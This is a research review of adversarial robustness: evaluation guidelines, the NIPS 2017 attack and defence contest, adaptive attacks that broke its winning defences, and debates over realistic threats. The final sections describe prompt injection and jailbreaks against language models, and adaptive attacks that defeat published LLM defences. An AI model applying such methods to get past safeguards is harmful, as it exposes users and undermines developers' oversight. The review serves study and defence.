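In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, Papernot and Kurakin, published guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They asked researchers to state what the attacker knows and may change, and to release their code and models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) highlights three more of their recommendations: design adaptive attacks, use several kinds of attack, and check that each has run long enough to converge.

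The guidelines also include simple checks that can reveal a faulty attack:

- A larger ε should never make the attack less successful. At an ε of 128, the attacker can turn every picture the same shade of grey, so accuracy should fall to chance.
- An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as a single-step attack on the same digital files.
- An attack with full access to the model should do better than one that relies on transfer.

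The program that divided by 255 twice would fail the first check, because its accuracy would stay almost the same as ε rose to 128. If a defence fails one of these checks, the most likely explanation is that the attack isn't working properly. A defence that passes them all may still not be robust, because the attack may work properly but be badly suited to that defence.

### Does shared code still help?

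Running a well-tested attack from a library prevents simple errors such as a wrongly scaled ε, provided that the library's code is correct. Cinà and colleagues tested this with AttackBench, a benchmark of 102 attacks, nine networks and two datasets. For each network, they found the lowest accuracy that any attack produced at each perturbation size. They then scored each attack by how close it came to these lowest accuracies, with 100% for an attack that matched them at every size.

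On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in ART, so a researcher who relied on the ART version could easily have overestimated a defence. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Other library attacks crashed under certain conditions or mishandled label numbering.

A fault in a popular library can therefore distort many papers, but the same fault in one group's private code would be harder for others to find. Cinà and colleagues could identify the weak version because several public libraries offered the same attack, and they could run every version on the same networks.

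## What did the NIPS 2017 attack and defence competition find, and did the winners hold up?

The winning defence classified 95.3% of the adversarial images correctly on average, but only 11.8% of the images made by the most damaging attack. In 2018, other researchers designed attacks against the first- and second-placed defences and reduced the accuracy of both to about zero.

### How the contest worked

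Researchers who test their own defence may unknowingly use a weak attack, and a shared library only partly solves this problem. Google Brain therefore organised a contest for the NIPS 2017 conference in which rival teams supplied the attacks. According to the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues, the final round had three tracks, with 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences.

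Teams submitted programs through the data science contest website Kaggle, and the organisers ran them on 100 cloud computers. Teams had 1,000 public images to work with and could enter three development rounds in August and September 2017. The final round used 5,000 secret images. The organisers collected new pictures, labelled them with a trained ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. This favours pictures that a standard network already recognises, so accuracy in the contest isn't directly comparable with accuracy on ImageNet's own photographs.

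For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew ε, the limit on how much an attack could change an image, at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16. They told the attack programs the limit and clipped any change that exceeded it. A program had 500 seconds per batch, and several leading attacks used nearly all of it. Every defence then had to classify the images from every attack, which would have taken about 83 million classifications if no program had failed. The attackers could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer.

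A defence d earned one point for each image it labelled correctly, and its score was

score(d) = (1 / (|A| · N)) · Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

Here A is the set of attacks that counted, N is the number of images, a(Iₖ) is the version of image k made by attack a, and yₖ is the correct label. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The organisers left out any attack that crashed or ran out of time on some of the images. The winning defence earned 691,044 points and a score of 0.953164, so the maximum was

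691,044 / 0.953164 ≈ 725,000 = 145 × 5,000

Eleven of the 156 attacks therefore didn't count. Attacks earned a point each time a defence gave a wrong answer or, in the targeted track, the chosen wrong answer. The same calculation for the attacks' scores gives 525,000 possible points, so 105 of the 107 defences counted.

### The baseline defence and gradient masking

The organisers provided simple entries for teams to beat. The baseline defence came from the companion study on ImageNet, in which Kurakin and colleagues applied adversarial training to a much larger dataset than usual. They trained Inception v3 on images from one-step attacks, because every extra attack step requires another pass of backpropagation. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) was the first to apply multi-step adversarial training to ImageNet, using 53 parallel workers.

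The trained network resisted one-step attacks but not iterative ones. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that black-box attacks could also fool such networks, although Kurakin and colleagues had expected otherwise because iterative attacks transferred poorly. Training on one-step attacks can lower the loss by making the network robust, or by curving the loss near each picture so that the gradient points in a harmless direction. The second outcome is called gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from the attacker without removing the underlying errors.

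A single pixel value is enough to illustrate this. Suppose an attacker may shift it by up to 8, and a shift of δ gives a loss of

J(δ) = 1 + 0.1δ − 0.3 sin(δ)

with the angle in radians. Without the sine term, the slope would be 0.1 everywhere, and the fast method would shift the value by +8 and raise the loss from 1 to 1.8. The sine term makes the slope at δ = 0 negative, so the fast method shifts the value by −8, and the loss falls to 0.5. Yet a shift of +8 would still have raised it to 1.5. An attacker could find that shift by computing the gradient on a similar network without the ripple. A small random step first would also help, because the slope is positive again at δ = 2 and δ = −2.

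Tramèr and colleagues found both weaknesses in the adversarially trained Inception v3. At an ε of 16, the network misclassified 26.6% of one-step images made with its own gradient and 36.3% of those made on an ordinary Inception v4. The attack with full access did worse than the transferred one, which is a sign of masking. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient also made the one-step attack considerably stronger.

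Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained can't weaken these examples by distorting its own loss. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way won the first development round, and Tramèr and colleagues then released it. Most of the leading teams in the final built on the released network, but on its own it came 56th, with a score of 77.3%. Attackers could download it too, which probably explains why its accuracy against its worst attack was 1.9%.

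### The momentum attack

A team from Tsinghua University called TSAIL won both attack tracks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain the method, which changes the basic iterative method so that each step follows a running total of the gradients:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇J(Xₙ, y) / ‖∇J(Xₙ, y)‖₁

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ Xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁) }

The total starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its components' magnitudes keeps any one step from dominating. The factor μ sets how much of the previous total to keep at each step. The team used μ = 1, which adds up all the scaled gradients so far.

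Suppose the scaled gradients for one pixel value over five steps are 3, 2, −1, 2 and −1. The basic method follows the sign of each gradient, so the value ends up one step from where it started. The running totals are 3, 5, 4, 6 and 5, all positive, so the momentum attack moves the value five steps in the same direction.

Dong and colleagues ran the attack for ten steps with an ε of 16 on 1,000 images that all the networks had classified correctly. The table gives the share of adversarial images made using Inception v3 that each network misclassified.

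| Network tested | Fast method | Basic iterative method | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet v2 152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

Momentum keeps the full strength of an iterative attack on the known network and roughly doubles its success rate on the others. Dong and colleagues attribute this to steadier steps, which are less likely to end in a region that fools only one network. They also mention that steadier steps produce a larger total change, five times as large in the example above, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

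To improve transfer further, the team used an ensemble attack that combined the networks' logits:

l(X) = Σₖ wₖ · lₖ(X)

where lₖ(X) are the logits of network k and the weights wₖ add up to 1. The attack then uses the cross-entropy loss of the combined logits. With equal weights, this amounts to taking a geometric mean of the networks' probabilities, the kind of average that Elsayed and colleagues used for their experiment on people. Images made on three networks in this way fooled Inception v3, which was not among them, 87.9% of the time. Averaging the probabilities directly gave 83.3%, and averaging the losses gave 81.9%.

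The untargeted entry attacked eight networks, including three with ensemble adversarial training. Many defences used the same public networks, so the attack was partly white-box in practice. This overlap matters more for the targeted track, where the team had seen no transfer and attacked a few widely used networks. The team's winning targeted score of 40.2% therefore probably reflects how many defenders had built on those networks.

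### The guided denoiser

The same Tsinghua team also won the defence track, with a neural network that cleans the image before the classifier sees it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained a network D to estimate the perturbation in an adversarial image X′, which the defence then subtracts:

X̂ = X′ − D(X′)

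Liao and colleagues found that training the denoiser D to minimise the pixel error ‖X̂ − X‖₁ between the cleaned image X̂ and the original X didn't work well. On images made to fool an undefended Inception v3 at an ε of 16, this denoiser removed more than 60% of the pixel error, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without any defence. The small errors that remained grew from layer to layer of the classifier until they changed its answer.

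The team therefore compared what the two images produce inside the classifier and minimised

‖f_l(X̂) − f_l(X)‖₁

where f_l is the output of a late layer. A two-pixel example shows why this can help. Suppose a classifier's score is the first pixel value minus the second, and an attacker changes the values by +1 and −1, which raises the score by 2. A pixel-based denoiser that removes half of each change still leaves the score 1 too high. A guided denoiser might leave both values 3 too high, which is a much larger pixel error but has no effect on the score.

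The real denoiser behaved similarly. Liao and colleagues found that it added more noise to the picture than it removed, yet accuracy in the same test rose to 69.2% when they used the logits as the late layer. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. The denoiser also protected a different classifier and worked on classes that were not in its training data.

For the contest, the team trained a separate denoiser for each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' logits. Two of the classifiers already had ensemble adversarial training, so the winning score doesn't isolate the denoisers' contribution.

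### Random resizing and padding

The runner-up in the defence track, a team called iyswim, changed the size and position of the picture at random. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), the defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide picture to a random width r between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at random in a black square 331 pixels wide. There are 332 − r possible positions in each direction, so the number of patterns is

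Σ (332 − r)² = 12,528

The idea behind random resizing and padding is that an iterative attack relies on precise pixel values and fails when they shift. In one test, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled Inception v3 on every image, but with the defence added, the network classified 96.9% of those images correctly.

The contest entry added this step to the public network from Tramèr and colleagues and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. The organisers' baseline was the same network without the extra step, so the comparison isolates the effect of the change unusually well. Randomisation and averaging raised the mean accuracy from 77.3% to 92.4% and the accuracy against the worst attack from 1.9% to 25.2%.

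Yerkebulan Berdibekov, competing as erko, came fourth with an even simpler method. He replaced each pixel value with the median of a 2 by 2 window and passed the result to several adversarially trained networks. In his own tests at an ε of 16, images designed on the four networks he used fooled the group every time without the filter and 39% of the time with it. The filter made little difference to ordinary networks, so he doubted that it was removing the attack.

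### How the ranking depends on the measure

After the contest, the organisers also calculated each defence's accuracy against the single attack that harmed it most.

| Rank | Team | Average accuracy | Accuracy against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
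| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

By this measure, the top four defences rank in reverse order, and the best defence is the one that came 24th. A single attack has too little weight to change the average much. The worst attack on the winner left it with 592 correct answers out of 5,000, but without that attack its average would have risen only from 95.3% to 95.9%.

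The average is the right measure if an attacker picks one of the 145 programs at random. An attacker who can try several and see which works would get closer to the worst case. Even 53.6% may be too high, because it comes from using one attack on every picture, and the competition report gives no score for an attacker who picks the best program for each picture.

The untargeted attacks show a similar pattern. The last column gives the share of wrong answers from the defence that resisted each attack best.

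| Rank | Team | Average success | Success against the hardest defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| 2 | Sangxia | 77.7% | 34.1% |
| 3 | Stanford & Sun | 77.4% | 27.2% |
| 4 | iwiwi | 76.9% | 13.5% |
| 5 | toshi_k | 75.6% | 33.2% |
| 44 | Baseline (fast method) | 34.6% | 1.7% |

Sangxia Huang's attack scored within half a point of the winner's on average and two and a half times as high against the hardest defence. It applied a small random geometric distortion to the picture before computing each gradient, much as expectation over transformation does. This may have helped against defences that resize or shift the picture, though the contest didn't test that separately.

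The team iwiwi instead trained a neural network to produce the perturbations. Its attack took 76 seconds per batch, compared with 423 for the winner's. The attack came first in an unofficial ranking similar to Google's PageRank, which the team took as a sign that it was especially effective against strong defences. Its score of 13.5% against the hardest defence doesn't fit that interpretation well, but that is the result against only one defence.

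In the targeted track, the best attack scored twice the baseline's 20.0%, but every attack failed to produce the chosen label even once against at least one defence. Huang found that the random distortions that helped his untargeted attack made targeted attacks much worse, even on networks whose weights he had.

### Attacks designed for the winning defences

Within months of the contest, three studies tried adaptive attacks on the two leading methods.

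The denoiser was easy to attack because it is an ordinary neural network. An attacker can backpropagate through the classifier and then through the denoiser. Liao and colleagues had not tried this. Their "white-box" tests used adversarial images made against the classifier alone, and they acknowledge in a footnote that such attacks should be called "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used the team's released code to run standard projected gradient descent through the whole system. At an ε of 4, accuracy fell to 0%, and the attack produced the attacker's chosen label every time.

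Random resizing posed a different obstacle because the attacker can't know which pattern the defence will use. Xie and colleagues had called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack tuned its images to a small, fixed set of patterns. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out that the attacker doesn't need to check every pattern. They used expectation over transformation, the method behind the turtle, with the defence's random patterns as the transformations. This reduced the accuracy of a randomised Inception v3 from 32.8% to 0.0% at an ε of about 8. The attack also produced the attacker's chosen label on every image, even though the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the defence was wrong ten times out of ten.

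Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues at DeepMind independently reached the same result in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), with an ε of only 2.

| Defence | ε | Accuracy in the earlier type of test | Accuracy under an adaptive attack | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | 2 | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Guided denoiser | 4 | – | 0% | Athalye and Carlini |
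| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 36% | about 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 8 | 32.8% | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |

The tests of randomisation didn't use the exact contest entry, which also had adversarial training. That training is unlikely to have protected it. In Berdibekov's experiments, an attack designed on the public network the entry used and three similar ones fooled that network 94% of the time at an ε of 16.

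Uesato and colleagues call the gap between measured and true robustness "obscurity". By their measure, the denoiser's apparent accuracy of 75% was entirely obscurity. The term is broader than gradient masking because it also covers cases like this one, where the gradients were usable but earlier tests had not used them.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference, including random resizing. Seven of them relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that comes from a defence's design. They describe three kinds of obstacle and a way around each:

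| Obstacle to the gradient | Example | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no useful gradient | JPEG compression | Run the step normally, but compute the gradient as if a smooth substitute had taken its place |
| Randomness | Random resizing | Average the gradient over many random choices |
| A very long chain of calculations | Repeatedly adjusting an image before classifying it | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain |

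These techniques completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the seventh. The two other defences, which did not rely on obfuscated gradients, both used forms of adversarial training. The stronger one trained on examples generated by projected gradient descent and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ε of about 8.

### Was a contest the right test?

Kurakin and colleagues argued that a contest is a useful compromise between a mathematical proof, which is rarely possible for deep networks, and a test by the defence's own designers. Independent attackers have a strong incentive to look for weaknesses, and Kurakin and colleagues called the contest "a much better simulation of a real-life security scenario" than a designer's own test.

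The results support part of this case. Outside teams more than doubled the success rate of the baseline attack and exposed the weakness of a baseline defence that had won the first development round. Uesato and colleagues also credit such standard tests with real progress against attackers who know nothing about the defence.

But the rules gave attackers little reason to break the best defence in particular. Defeating it completely was worth at most 1/105 of an attack's score, the same as defeating the weakest one. Attackers and defenders also submitted their final programs by the same deadline, so no attacker could study the finished defences. Athalye and Carlini argue that a serious attacker would at least consider that a defence might be in place, and that even in a black-box attack, only the defence's exact parameters should be secret.

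The organisers' most optimistic conclusion was that practical systems may be able to achieve "reasonable" robustness against black-box attacks. The winner's score of 11.8% is evidence against this, because it comes from a black-box attack that could not send any queries. The adaptive attacks of 2018 don't contradict the contest's scores, since they assumed a much better-informed attacker, but they show that the scores are a poor guide to how a defence performs once an attacker has its code and weights.

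### What the 2018 challenge changed

The 2018 contest, which Kurakin again helped organise, let attackers interact with the models. In their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) criticised the 2017 format, writing that defending against general-purpose adversarial images is much simpler than resisting an attack made for a specific model. For each picture, an attack could now send a model up to 1,000 images of its own design and receive the label the model chose, but not probabilities or gradients.

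The aim also changed, from causing a mistake within a fixed ε to finding the smallest change, measured by its L2 norm, that would cause one. For each picture, the organisers took the smallest successful change found by any of the five best attacks, and a model's score was the median of these values. If one attack needs changes of 2, 9 and 4 on three pictures, and another needs 7, 3 and 5, the smallest values are 2, 3 and 4, so the model scores 3. A single strong attack could therefore sharply lower a model's score, which the 2017 average had prevented. The organisers scored attacks only against the five best models, so teams had a reason to concentrate on the hardest targets.

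The median can also mislead, because a model can score well even if tiny changes fool it on nearly half of the images. The images were smaller than in 2017, at 64 pixels wide, and the task was easier, with 200 classes. Another rule required a model to give the same answer each time it received the same image, which would have excluded random resizing in its 2017 form.

The leading methods changed as well. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-placed entry in the targeted attack track, reports that most of the winning models used variations of ensemble adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent". The winning defence used the training method from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), and attackers needed changes 11.41% larger on average to fool it than to fool the second-placed defence. Most of the winning attackers still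 relied on transfer from large groups of adversarially trained networks, even though they could now query their targets.

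## How realistic a threat are these attacks?

Someone who wants to fool a vision system usually has easier options than computing an adversarial image, and documented attackers have used masks, wigs and cropped pictures. Language models are more exposed because ordinary text can mislead them and many can now take actions based on it.

### Which attackers need invisible changes?

A month after the reprogramming paper, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) criticised the field in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They reviewed defences against adversarial examples, many of which their designers had presented as security measures. Four of the five authors, including Goodfellow, worked at Google Brain.

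Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change it only within a small limit such as ε, and wins if the model makes a mistake. The researchers sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, to find out who would face such rules in practice.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with changes nobody can see | None found |
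| A given picture with any changes that preserve its content | A pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that seems genuine to a person | Banned visitors disguising themselves from a face recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that contains a certain message or function | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

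People watching a pirated stream want it to evade detection, so they will put up with odd cropping or a large border, tricks that pirates already use. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with invisible changes and found no convincing case. A subtle change can help an attacker avoid blame or go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who can't make a subtle change can still make an obvious one.

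The best-known example is the stop sign. An attacker who wants cars to miss it can put a bag over it or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every distance and angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down. An attacker who wants cars to see a false sign only needs a picture of a real one, such as a shop-bought T-shirt with a speed limit on it.

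The comparison leaves out how long an attack lasts. Drivers are likely to report a fallen stop sign, but a sticker that looks like graffiti might stay up for weeks. However, such stickers seldom worked in the tests on production cars.

Gilmer and colleagues made a similar argument about the printed spectacle frames. At a guarded checkpoint, the glasses fool only the camera, while a good prosthetic mask could also fool the guard.

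### Attacks that change nothing

An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. If the model's error rate is e, the chance of at least one mistake in n random pictures is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

Inception v3 misclassifies 21.2% of ordinary validation photographs, so an attacker who submitted ten at random would get at least one mistake about 91% of the time. Many defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered photographs.

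Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point, and the paper includes his view. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. The fast method leads straight to an error in most undefended models, and the same error often works on other models. How much ordinary accuracy a defence may cost then depends on how often attackers appear. Suppose a defence loses c percentage points on ordinary inputs and gains g points on attacked ones. It pays off if the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

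c / (c + g)

The threshold was 7.1%, or about one input in 14, for one defence that Goodfellow had helped to develop. A spam filter may well face attacks at that rate, but a car's camera almost certainly doesn't.

### A toy problem that stayed a toy

Researchers first limited pixel changes for convenience, because the limit lets them keep a picture's original label and score a model automatically. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this setup was meant as a toy problem in the 2014 paper on the fast method, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

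Gilmer and colleagues tested a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to read MNIST digits. Nobody had broken it with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new attack left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone but could change the rest of the background by any amount. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing randomly placed lines across a digit also fooled the network after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of how the network worked.

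The criticism applies more to some of Google Brain's attacks than to others. The 2016 attack with printed photographs followed the usual rules, starting from a random picture and changing it by no more than ε. The toaster patch did not follow these rules, and Gilmer and colleagues cite it as similar in spirit to their own background attack.

They advised researchers to start from a real system and consider ways to protect it besides changing the model. For example, a voice assistant that alerts its owner to every command makes hidden commands harder to exploit. They also advised researchers who study small changes for reasons other than security to state those reasons. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, for instance, says that resistance to attack measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy does not.

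### Bird or bicycle?

Two months later, another group at Google Brain proposed a contest without the usual limits on attackers. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) chose a task that people find trivial, telling a bird from a bicycle. A model could answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It lost if it gave the wrong answer to even one picture that all the human judges had labelled the same way.

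In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) allowed attackers to submit any clear picture of a bird or a bicycle, including photographs, 3D renderings, edited composites and the output of image generators. Judges would throw out ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle.

The rules addressed several weaknesses of the 2017 competition:

- Attackers received each defence's code and weights, so they could design an attack for it.
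- The contest had no closing date, and a new defence had to withstand every picture submitted before it.
- One confident mistake was enough to break a defence, however well it did on average.

To stop models from abstaining on everything, Brown and colleagues required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of normal pictures. A review board would select promising defences, and the first to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. The other half would go to attackers who broke a defence. The organisers would decide the amount later.

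The researchers wanted to see models beat three fixed attacks before opening the contest. The table shows accuracy in this warm-up, where a model could abstain on a fifth of the pictures.

| Model | Submitted | Small pixel changes | Shifts and rotations | Search along the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | September 2018 | 1.6% | 92.2% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 95% |
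| Qin and Uesato | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full contest seems never to have opened. According to the project's page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, the organisers were checking the last entry and "preparing to launch" it. Ecosyste.ms dates that notice to April 2020 and the last change to the project's files to September 2020.

Brown and colleagues had expected many entries to withstand the fixed attacks but not others. The winning model's perfect score therefore doesn't show that it would have lasted 90 days against people free to submit any picture.

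### What real attackers do

Evidence from practice supports much of the 2018 critique. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that security teams have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. The researchers came from universities and companies, including Meta and the security firm Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

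Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify thousands of pages and passed them to human analysts. The number was 9,000 according to the researchers' 2023 slides and 4,600 according to a later government report. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. A smaller set seemed designed to evade the detector. In these, the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used an optimised attack.

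This sample can't show how common optimised attacks are. It contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, and a successful attack would have made it classify the page as harmless with high confidence. The incident database also misses attacks that nobody recognised. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes how hard it is to tell an attack from an unusual but genuine input. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their slides about whether real attackers compute gradients, which is more cautious than their paper's title.

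They also explain why attackers might not bother with these attacks. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, and the first layers block attacks that rely on many queries. The system combines the results of different layers and delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

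Research papers rarely account for such costs. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples, but the subject still "looks futuristic" to practitioners.

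*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, still reports no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. It relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### The official list of attacks

The US standards body NIST treats the subject as an established security problem. The 2025 edition of its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It lists adversarial examples under "evasion", with a separate entry for black-box attacks.

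The section on real-world evasion contains little that resembles the research. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures or videos of other people. Many of these attempts came from people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. US prosecutors say that a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud. These attackers wanted to pass as somebody else, as the wearers of the printed glasses did, but they used simpler disguises.

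Vassilev and colleagues also list successful attacks on commercial filters for malware and email, but these were demonstrations by researchers. The altered stop signs and glasses in their introduction also came from research. The list therefore shows that many deployed systems have this weakness, but it does not show that criminals exploit it with optimised inputs. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that building models that resist evasion and stay accurate is still an open problem.

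### When the target can act

Researchers have always had reasons to take the weakness seriously beyond its use by today's criminals. In the report on the 2017 competition, Kurakin and colleagues wrote that similar flaws "could be used to compromise and control highly powerful AIs", and that robustness is therefore an important part of AI safety.

This went well beyond the evidence of the time. An attacker who fools an image classifier gets a wrong label, and even reprogramming gets them only a small calculation. But many language models now send emails, change files and run commands, so a successful prompt injection can do real damage.

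Defences for language models have failed in much the same way as the image defences of 2018. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users get a model to produce content that its developer forbids. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two of the defences, a fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

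Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. They held a public competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively succeeded in every scenario tested. As with image classifiers, real attackers may not compute gradients, but this is less reassuring for language models because far more people can write a misleading message than can optimise a picture.

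The tests with misleading words in a scene showed that models that also read images have the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues did not test such models.

The results don't measure the risk of using a particular product. The researchers gave attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, rather than how much effort it would take. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas a company can combine several and block suspicious accounts, as Facebook does with spam.

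### Why robustness is harder to measure in language models

Carlini and Tramèr had broken many image defences. In a position paper for the 2026 ICML conference, they and two colleagues compare that field with work on language models, and doubt that researchers can even tell whether language models are improving (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Position*).

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
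|---|---|---|
| A successful attack | A wrong label | Harmful text or actions, with no formal definition of harm |
| What the attacker may do | Usually change each pixel by at most ε | Write almost anything, and in some tests retrain the model |
| Finding the worst input | Follow the gradient | Rely largely on human ingenuity |
| Scoring | Count the errors | Often ask another language model to judge |
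| Repeating the test | Use the same network | Often impossible, because companies change their models without notice |

An image attack needs a limit on what the attacker can change, because the right label depends on what the picture shows and the attacker could otherwise replace the cat with a dog. There is no such limit when the attacker's goal is to get a model to explain how to build a bomb. The developer never wants the model to do that, whatever the request looks like, so any limit on the request would be artificial.

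Some automated judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score, because both miss the same harmful answers.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones, citing Gilmer and colleagues' critique. But Gilmer and colleagues undervalued an advantage of the toy problem, which is that a fixed ε and a public network let other researchers show within months that a defence didn't work. Rando and colleagues want scientific work to keep using such narrow problems, alongside demonstrations of real harm, and each paper to state which of the two it offers.

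They accept that newer language models are generally harder to attack, but they distinguish the typical attempt from the worst case. The winning defence in the 2017 competition likewise did far better on average than against its worst attack. For an assistant with access to someone's email, the worst case matters more, because an attacker can keep trying. If a defence stops 99.9% of independent attempts, an attacker who tries 1,000 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.
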